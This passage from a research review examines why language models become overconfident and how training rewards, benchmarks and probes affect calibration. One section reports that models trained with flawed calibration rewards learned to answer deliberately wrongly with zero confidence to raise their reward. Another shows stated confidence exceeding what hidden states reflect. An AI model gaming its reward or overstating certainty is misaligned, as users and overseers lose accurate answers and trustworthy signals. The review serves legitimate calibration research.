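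A penalty also works only if the model can tell roughly how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model acts as though it were 94% sure of every answer but is right 51% of the time. If it were told to answer only when more than 75% sure, it would answer everything and score 0.51 − 0.49 × 3 = −0.96 points per question. The poor score would reveal the overconfidence, but a developer would still have to fix it through training.

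Kalai and colleagues acknowledge further limits of their scheme. It has only three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"), so a small slip counts the same as a serious fabrication, and a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. It doesn't cover other ways a model can express doubt, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question. It also can't be used to judge an answer that depends on what the user meant but didn't write.

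### Whether benchmarks have changed

A year later, mainstream benchmarks show little sign of having changed. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still described current training and evaluation as rewarding confident guessing. Some developers' own reports are exceptions, such as Anthropic's, which uses a net accuracy score that counts wrong answers against a model.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose making calibration a standard part of evaluation. Every benchmark result would include a calibration score, leaderboards would add a column for it, and reviewers would treat a missing score as a flaw, much like missing basic training settings. They argue that the obstacle is convention, and that adding the score would take little extra work on most current benchmarks because it requires only a measure of confidence and a judgement of whether each answer is right.

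Their proposal is compatible with a penalty for wrong answers, but the two would put different pressure on developers. A penalty changes the main score, so a model that guesses when unsure would drop in the rankings. A separate column doesn't affect the rankings, so developers could ignore the column if customers and journalists looked only at accuracy. But the column would also reveal overconfidence on multiple-choice tests, where models can't abstain.

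Neither change is straightforward for long, open-ended answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for such answers. They want work on these definitions to continue alongside the reporting of calibration scores on simpler tasks. Their paper contains no new experiments, so it doesn't test whether publishing those scores would lead developers to build better-calibrated models.

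## Whether overconfidence also appears without human judges

In RLVR, a program checks the answers, so raters' preference for confident wording can't influence the reward. If models trained this way also become overconfident, that preference isn't necessary for overconfidence, though it may still add to it. The view that the training objective causes overconfidence predicts that they will, because a right-or-wrong reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If RLVR left confidence unchanged, raters and reward models would be the more likely causes.

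### How a right-or-wrong reward affects confidence

A right-or-wrong reward favours always making the best guess, so RLVR should push sampled confidence towards 100% even if the model is only 70% sure of that guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency in practice, where training for average reward leaves much of a model's probability on a single output.

When the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer earns 1 point whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence, and a wrong one earns 0 either way. The reward therefore doesn't favour high numbers, but it doesn't penalise overstatement either. Training can still change stated confidence indirectly, for instance by changing the reasoning that comes before it.

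Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a proof that RLVR leads to overconfidence. They argue that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response to a given question. That is too strong, because if a question has several correct responses, any split among them earns the same reward. A model that always answers a question correctly is also right to be certain, so it becomes overconfident only if its certainty spreads to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a small change to a question barely alters the model's probabilities but can change the right answer.

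### Stated confidence before and after RLVR

The cleanest test is in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT. In their main experiments, they applied RLVR to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, with no instruction tuning, preference training or KL penalty. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many with some of the relevant paragraphs missing, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then asked each model to state its confidence along with its answer.

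In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on two models at Cohere Labs, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, using 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Before this training, both models had already learned to state a confidence in the required format. The table shows results from both studies, including some on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the Cohere models had not trained on.

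| Model and test | Accuracy before | ECE before | Accuracy after RLVR | ECE after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA: six other datasets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics: mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics: five other datasets | 47.8% | 0.45 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
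| Cohere 7B: mathematics | 76.1% | 0.21 | 78.9% | 0.21 |
| Cohere 7B: GPQA | 35.7% | 0.42 | 38.6% | 0.61 |
| Cohere 30B: mathematics | 75.1% | 0.14 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| Cohere 30B: GPQA | 54.0% | 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.40 |

After RLVR, accuracy and ECE add up to about 1.00 in every row, so the models' stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every question. Before RLVR, the sums ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell on the kind of question it had trained on, but only because its accuracy rose so much. On other kinds, RLVR made calibration worse. The Cohere models' ECE also rose on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best combination of ECE and AUC from each run, so the comparison did not use an unusually bad point in RLVR training.

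The models' stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the kinds of question used in training, its AUC after RLVR was between 0.47 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

However, most of the overconfidence in Qwen2.5-7B predated RLVR. The base model got 40% of the HotpotQA questions right while claiming about 93% confidence, so RLVR can explain only the last few points. This is consistent with the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are usually well calibrated, because they measured sampled confidence rather than stated confidence. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the statements of confidence that people write, and people who write that they are 95% sure of a fact probably have some reason to be. A base model that copies these statements without the knowledge behind them will overstate its confidence, as a model does when it imitates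 a well-informed contractor.

RLVR had a larger effect on the Cohere models. On GPQA, their average stated confidence rose from at most 79% to nearly 100%.

### Token confidence on mathematics problems

Ma and colleagues also report higher confidence after RLVR. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, starting from the finished assistant with its extended reasoning switched off. The model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

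ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so they also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over five sets of competition problems.

| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token confidence, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
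| Stated confidence, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(The paper gives an average ECE of 0.248 for token confidence after RLVR, but its figures for the five sets average 0.263.)

PCE rose for token confidence but fell for stated confidence. The rise is also hard to interpret, because the reported PCE (0.362) is larger than the ECE (0.263). That should be impossible under the paper's formula, in which PCE sums only some of the terms in ECE. Perhaps Ma and colleagues averaged over only the overconfident bins, in which case PCE could rise even as total overconfidence fell.

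The confidence curve doesn't match the reported ECE, which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On the 2024 AIME problems, the trained model was 42.5% accurate, so the curve's confidence of 0.98 implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.37. The curve and the ECE must therefore come from different measurements. The study is good evidence that token confidence rose during RLVR, but it doesn't establish how much calibration worsened.

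Huang and colleagues similarly conclude from the Tülu 3 models that unconstrained reward training increases confident errors, whether the reward comes from preferences or from a checking program. Confident errors rose again in the models' final RLVR stage. But that stage came after DPO, so the results can't show what RLVR does to a model without preference training.

### When the algorithm adds overconfidence

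The training algorithm can cause some overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained two models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. One was a minimal model that picked a probability for each of 20 categories. The other was Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a chosen feature of a cell.

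With GRPO, expected calibration error was 0.24 for the minimal model and 0.29 for Qwen3-4B. With PPO, it was below 0.01 and 0.04, respectively. GRPO did as well as PPO when it no longer divided each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

An example shows why that step matters. Suppose the outcome occurs 70% of the time, and half the sampled predictions are 0.7 and half are 0.9. When the outcome occurs, 0.9 earns 0.25 more than 0.7. When it doesn't, 0.7 earns 1.10 more than 0.9. On average, the accurate prediction wins by

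0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.15.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps equal to 2, which removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong. The overconfident prediction now scores higher on average, by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

This can't explain the results from Cohere, because Finlay and colleagues left the step out and RLVR still made their models nearly certain. The PPO result is more relevant to human feedback, since OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT. PPO can produce well-calibrated predictions if the reward is a proper scoring rule, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily damage calibration.

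### Before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model may be better calibrated than an ordinary assistant even if RLVR has made its calibration worse, because reasoning at length can improve it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than non-reasoning ones. When the researchers gave non-reasoning models three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to copy, calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures without further training.

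Extra reasoning helped less in the experiments by Damani and colleagues. They asked the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, which lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* compares training methods at different points in the reasoning. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained three versions on the same mix of mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions from a larger reasoning model. The RLVR version learned from right-or-wrong rewards. The third version, trained with on-policy distillation, wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token.

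Their confidence score measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few candidates for the next token. It can rank problems and solutions, but it has no ECE because it isn't a probability of being right. The first column below shows how well the score, measured before any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve. The other two columns show the accuracy of a vote among all the model's sampled solutions and of a vote among only the 10% with the highest confidence.

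| Model | AUC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After RLVR, the model tended to start out more confident on the problems it went on to fail. But once it had finished its solutions, it was the only trained model whose vote improved when only its most confident solutions were counted. The right-or-wrong reward depends on the final answer and gives no credit for signaling a problem's difficulty at the start.

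The SFT model's confidence during reasoning was the most useful for abandoning bad solutions early. On the 2024 AIME problems, stopping low-confidence attempts raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens. The distilled model's confidence became misleading later in the reasoning, when it was higher for incorrect solutions than for correct ones.

In these rankings, token probabilities in completed solutions still separated right answers from wrong ones after RLVR, whereas stated confidence in the other two studies barely did. The claim that RLVR simply destroys calibration therefore needs qualifying.

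### Rewards that include stated confidence

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, adding confidence to the reward should fix it. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

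p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. With p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 70% and 0.40 for 100%. Choosing a worse answer and reporting low confidence in it doesn't help either, because the highest possible average reward is p², which is only 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

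The random thresholds that Kalai and colleagues suggested for benchmarks would give half this expected reward if the threshold t were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the points were rescaled so that a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a more general link between the two approaches. Apart from constant bonuses, every reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence in this setting is equivalent to a weighted mix of penalties at different thresholds.

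RLCR produced better calibration than RLVR on the tasks used for training. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%. On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, with almost the same accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since ECE rose only to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip its analysis of uncertainty.

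The improvement carried over only partly to other datasets. ECE there was 0.21 for the HotpotQA model and 0.25 for the mathematics model, about half the RLVR figures but still large. The confidences that the HotpotQA model assigned to contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%. For the mathematics model, a short stage of SFT beforehand lowered ECE on other datasets to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

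### Confidence before and after reasoning

In CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, the model states its confidence before and after working on a problem, because more information is available afterward. If the model gets 6 of 10 sampled answers to a problem right, the target for the first confidence is 0.6 in all ten responses. The target for the second is 1 if that response's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model earns a point for a correct answer and loses reward according to the squared distance between each stated confidence and its target.

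The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer. All the models trained only on mathematics.

| Test | 7B, RLVR | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLVR | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
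| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in every row at both model sizes, but it didn't eliminate overconfidence on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. The models got only about 5% of those questions right, yet the 7B model's average confidence with CALIBER was still up to 35%.

The researchers tested whether the choice of targets mattered by swapping them. On mathematics, the swapped version of the 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than the original (0.024 against 0.028). On the three other datasets, the original version had the lower ECE at both model sizes.

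A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. In one comparison method, the 30B model stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUC was 0.51, about chance. The model was stating roughly its average accuracy for every problem.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model tries. If it writes 95% every time, it can't be rewarded for writing 60%. Finlay and colleagues had a similar problem when the first confidence collapsed to a few values early in training. They fixed it by training that confidence alone for 100 to 400 steps before adding the other rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* instead proposes supervised training with confidence targets based on the model's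 own sampled answers. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks with several reinforcement learning methods. A model that is uniformly overconfident when RLVR begins may therefore be harder to correct than one would expect from the reward formula.

### Rewards that teach deliberate mistakes

A model rewarded only for calibration can earn more by deliberately giving wrong answers. If the reward is the negative Brier score, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns at best −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, because the stated confidence matches the outcome exactly.

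Tan and colleagues tested how often models learn this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a modified HotpotQA, by question difficulty.

| Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 − (1 − q)² (RLCR) | −q² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
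| −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the calibration penalty, as in the third row, changes the best expected reward from p² to p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below 50%, so the model gets more reward by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

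The same doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Developers therefore can't assume that a flawed reward is safe just because it worked on one dataset.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence by different amounts. Across three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families, rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and the rewards harsher on overconfidence generally shifted the models toward underconfidence. The exception was one Qwen3-4B run with many badly formatted answers.

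Rewards that are sound in theory can still reduce accuracy. The reward that penalized overconfidence most gave no incentive for deliberate mistakes, but accuracy with it was 33% on easy problems from one mathematics set, compared with 53% under the plain correctness reward.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. If confident responses are more often right, making correct responses more likely also raises the model's average confidence, which in an overconfident model is already too high. But their proof treats accuracy as fixed when working out how to improve calibration, so it leaves out the fact that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

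Their main example is the 2024 AIME, where RLCR was 32.8% accurate and GRPO 40.0%, a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. When both models had to state a confidence, RLCR was more accurate on three of the other four mathematics sets, and its average over all five was only 0.9 points lower. RLCR did worse on all three programming benchmarks, by 1 to 5 points.

They propose rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, with each reward applied only to its own part of the response. On mathematics, this method reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Recombining the two rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Separating them therefore seems to help, even if the conflict isn't as fundamental as the proof suggests.

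Finlay and colleagues found that their 30B model was 42.8% accurate on GPQA after RLCR and 59.9% after RLVR, although the two versions were within a percentage point of each other on mathematics. CALIBER, which also combines its rewards, kept GPQA accuracy at 58.0%. A large loss of accuracy is therefore avoidable, but testing only on the training task could miss one.

### What this leaves open about human feedback

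RLVR on a base model led to near-certainty without raters or a reward model, so raters' preference for confidence isn't a necessary cause of overconfidence, though it may still be an important one in ordinary assistants. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, PPO with a reward model that favoured high confidence ratings also made a model claim certainty about almost every answer. Overconfidence can therefore come from a reward that ignores confidence or from one that favours it.

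To separate the two, researchers could train three copies of one checkpoint with the same prompts, algorithm and KL penalty, changing only the reward. One copy would learn from a program that checks answers, another from a reward model trained on human choices, and the third from that reward model with its bias against hedging removed. If the second copy became much more overconfident than the other two, the raters' bias would account for the difference. None of these studies makes that comparison, and the RLVR runs at MIT and Cohere also omitted the KL penalty that RLHF normally uses.

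Proper scoring rules are also harder to apply to human feedback because RLCR requires checking whether each answer is right. For many requests to assistants, no program can do this, and a developer has only the raters' judgement. PPO-M has the same limitation. If raters approved 90% of a model's answers on some subject but only 60% were true, a reward based on approval would train the model to state 90% confidence.

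## Whether the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty is lost or hidden

Retraining can make an overconfident model give more accurate confidence estimates, but this doesn't show whether the model already knew which of its answers were likely to be right or learned it during retraining. Assistant training may have erased this knowledge, or it may have left the knowledge intact and distorted only the probabilities and words that express it. A developer could correct a distortion by converting each confidence level into a more accurate one, but would have to teach the model erased knowledge again.

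### How much a single temperature can repair

The first evidence for the distortion view came from Anthropic's early models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question when the prompt listed lettered options. Versions that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 on three evaluations largely corrected their calibration.

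Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. The model computes a score for every possible token and divides each score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, this divides the log-odds of an answer with probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), by T. At T = 2.5, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.76, because its log-odds drop from 2.94 to 1.18. A confidence of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays the same at any temperature.

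A temperature of 2.5 restores the model's original confidence exactly only if training multiplied all the log-odds by 2.5. The table shows the effect of this temperature after that change and two others, for three questions on which the model's confidence was originally accurate.

| Effect of training on the log-odds | 0.50 becomes | 0.70 becomes | 0.90 becomes | All three after T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
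| Multiplies them by 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.996 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Adds 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.69, 0.76, 0.84 |
| Sets them all to 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76, 0.76, 0.76 |

If training added 2 to the log-odds, a true 0.50 would become 0.88, and the temperature would bring it back only to 0.69. Subtracting 2 would still restore every value, so a failed temperature correction is not evidence that information was erased. If training instead pushed every answer to 0.95, no conversion of the output could recover the original values, although the model's internal activity might still differ between the three questions.

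A reward for correct answers should roughly multiply the model's log-odds. At the optimum of the KL objective with β = 1/3, a reward of 1 point for correctness raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.89 and one of 0.90 to 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 then brings them back to 0.69 and 0.86. A fixed bonus for one reply, such as "True", would instead add a constant to the log-odds. We would expect Kadavath's result if Anthropic's rewards mostly strengthened answers the models already favoured.

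Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. They concluded only that there was hope that good calibration could survive some forms of fine-tuning.

### Asking assistants how sure they are

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the confidence RLHF models state is better calibrated than their probabilities. It used five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. Most of the companies behind these assistants didn't offer token probabilities, so the paper compared stated confidence with sampled confidence, based on ten answers to each question. Even so, later papers often describe the result as showing that stated confidence outperforms token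 probabilities.

The table shows their ECE figures averaged over the three datasets. In one version of the prompt, the model gave its best guess and a probability. In the other, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the guess with the highest probability.

| Model | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
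| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

When models gave one guess, their stated confidence had a lower ECE in 12 of the 15 model-dataset combinations, but the average fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. Asking for four guesses lowered the average to 0.13. Tian and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The models could state much better-calibrated confidence when the prompt made them divide it among several answers, which favours the distortion view.

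Better calibration did not always come with a better ranking of answers by how likely they were to be correct. Tian and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on only its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. On TriviaQA and SciQ, sampled confidence scored higher on this measure than one-guess stated confidence for both Claude 1 and Llama 2. Some of that advantage may come from higher accuracy, since the sampling method answers with the most common of ten attempts. For these two models, asking for a stated confidence brought average confidence closer to accuracy on TriviaQA but may have lost information about which answers to trust.

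They also fitted a temperature to each set of sampled confidences. GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell only from 0.445 to 0.334, a much smaller improvement than Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that GPT-4's calibration was damaged more, because when all ten sampled answers are identical the confidence is 1, and no temperature can lower that unless the researchers first cap it. A model can also give the same false answer every time to a TruthfulQA question about a common misconception, even if assistant training removed none of its knowledge of its own uncertainty.

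### Asking about every option

Experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues with six open models seem to contradict this. The researchers showed each model the four options of an MMLU question one at a time, each as the proposed answer, and asked how likely it was to be right. When asked for a percentage, the assistants in chat format had ECEs of 0.41 to 0.71.

The researchers also tried two other ways of asking. In one, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and read the probability of the token "true". In the other, the model chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table gives the average ECE over the six models.

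| Form of the question | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

These errors look far larger than Tian's mainly because three of every four answers in the test are wrong. A model that replies "95%" to everything has an ECE of 0.70 when it is asked about all four options, because only 25% of them are right, but an ECE of 0.20 when it is asked only about its own best answer and that answer is right 75% of the time. Some of the assistants in the open-model study were close to the first case. Tian and colleagues also tested mostly larger commercial models, and they describe squaring each group's error in their definition of ECE, so the two sets of numbers may not be on the same scale.

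The comparisons also differ. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence within the same assistant, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared assistants with their base models and found that tuned models state worse-calibrated confidence. Both findings can be true. The results do conflict on whether a stated number has lower error than the probability of "true". It did for GPT-3.5 Turbo on all three of Tian's datasets with one guess, but in the open models the stated percentage had about twice the error. The question format and the models both differ, and Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt can reverse such comparisons, which is a reason for caution about either result.

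On the same questions and options, the base models' ECE was 0.10 when the researchers read the probability of "true" and 0.39 when they asked for a percentage. Base models therefore have usable information about which options are right but fail to express it accurately as a percentage, even before anyone trains them as assistants. Training added 0.22 to the error of the percentage and 0.19 to the error of the token probability, but the gap between them already existed.

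### The same answer from the model and from the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then changed who appeared to have given the answer. They put the same proposed answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message. The assistants were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for the percentage and 27 for the phrase.

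The gap varied a lot between models. For the percentage, it was under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points in Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three forms of the question. On mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, the open models' average gaps ranged from 8 to 20 points.

The researchers note that this is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right, since it would otherwise have given a different one. That inference is partly sound in ordinary use. If a model gets 75% of questions right, an answer it picked is more likely to be correct than one someone else picked at random. The inference fails here because the researchers presented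 all four options as the model's own answers, including three wrong ones. The average confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

This is some of the clearest evidence that confidence can be too high for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge of the subject, because moving the answer adds no facts about the question. The user's version also gave confidences near zero to a group of wrong answers that the other version rated as high as 60%. The model had the information about those answers, and the conversation's format determined whether it used it.

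The improvement in ECE is less informative. In a test where 75% of answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence lowers ECE, even if the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence fell by 18.1 points and ECE by 17.9 when confidence was given as a percentage, and by 26.8 and 26.1 when it was given as a phrase. A general reduction in confidence would produce the same pattern, and the paper reports no AUC that would show whether the model also got better at ranking its answers.

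The experiment also doesn't show which stage of training creates the effect. A base model has no built-in way to distinguish its own words from a user's. Kadavath and colleagues observed in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to identify text as their own, though they already rated their own samples as more plausible than other answers. Assistant training adds chat-format markers that label who wrote each piece of text, and it could have strengthened an existing tendency.

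### Whether wrong answers still get lower confidence

AUC is a better test of lost information than ECE, because it depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, measured the AUC of token confidence for 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models were clearly overconfident. The more accurate ones were no better calibrated, but they did have higher AUCs, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUC. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.855 and Llama 3 70B 0.817, while Falcon 7B, which got only 29% of questions right, was near chance at 0.518.

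The researchers needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model should decline to answer. Using this threshold substantially improved scores when each wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty without erasing it.

Their data rule out complete erasure in the better models, but they tested no base models, so they can't show how much was lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B were both 67% accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's AUC was 0.757 and SOLAR's was 0.599. Training may have removed information from SOLAR that GPT-3.5 Turbo kept, or SOLAR's base model may never have had it.

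Comparisons before and after training suggest that the model's output loses a modest amount of information about its uncertainty. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, DPO lowered AUC slightly and GRPO barely changed it. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities less well calibrated and less useful for selecting answers. These results cover only the output, so the information could still be present earlier in the model's processing.

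### Reading confidence from inside the model

Researchers look for that information with probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability,

confidence = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the result predicts, on a set of training questions, whether the model's answer was right. The model itself doesn't change.

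Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested a probe on two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe reads the hidden state at the point between the reasoning and the answer. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then tested it on other TriviaQA questions and three more sets of factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

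| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

A probe that had learned only how often the model is right on TriviaQA would give about 73% for every question, and its ECE on EntityQuestions would be 0.46. The probe's actual ECE was 0.014, which means the hidden states reflected how much harder those questions were for the model. Yet the model's stated confidence was far above its accuracy. The probe also did better than stated confidence on every measure for Ministral-3-8B.

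The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers fitted it to labelled answers and the model had no such help. Rescaling the stated numbers on the same labels would lower their ECE too, but it could not raise their AUC. The probe's AUC was also higher, at 0.913 against 0.812 for the stated numbers on EntityQuestions and 0.826 against 0.705 on NQ-open. The stated numbers therefore lack information that the hidden states contain.

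Most of this information is about the question rather than the particular answer. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUC fell to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Using the probe to pick the best of several answers worked about as well as taking the most common one. So a probe on the model's hidden states is good at separating subjects the model knows from those it doesn't, but only slightly better than chance at detecting individual mistakes. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct.

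Other recent studies have found the same gap in different settings:

- In a model trained to forecast events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time.
- *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Probes reached AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.
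- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat stated confidence on factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics, though the gains in mathematics were modest.

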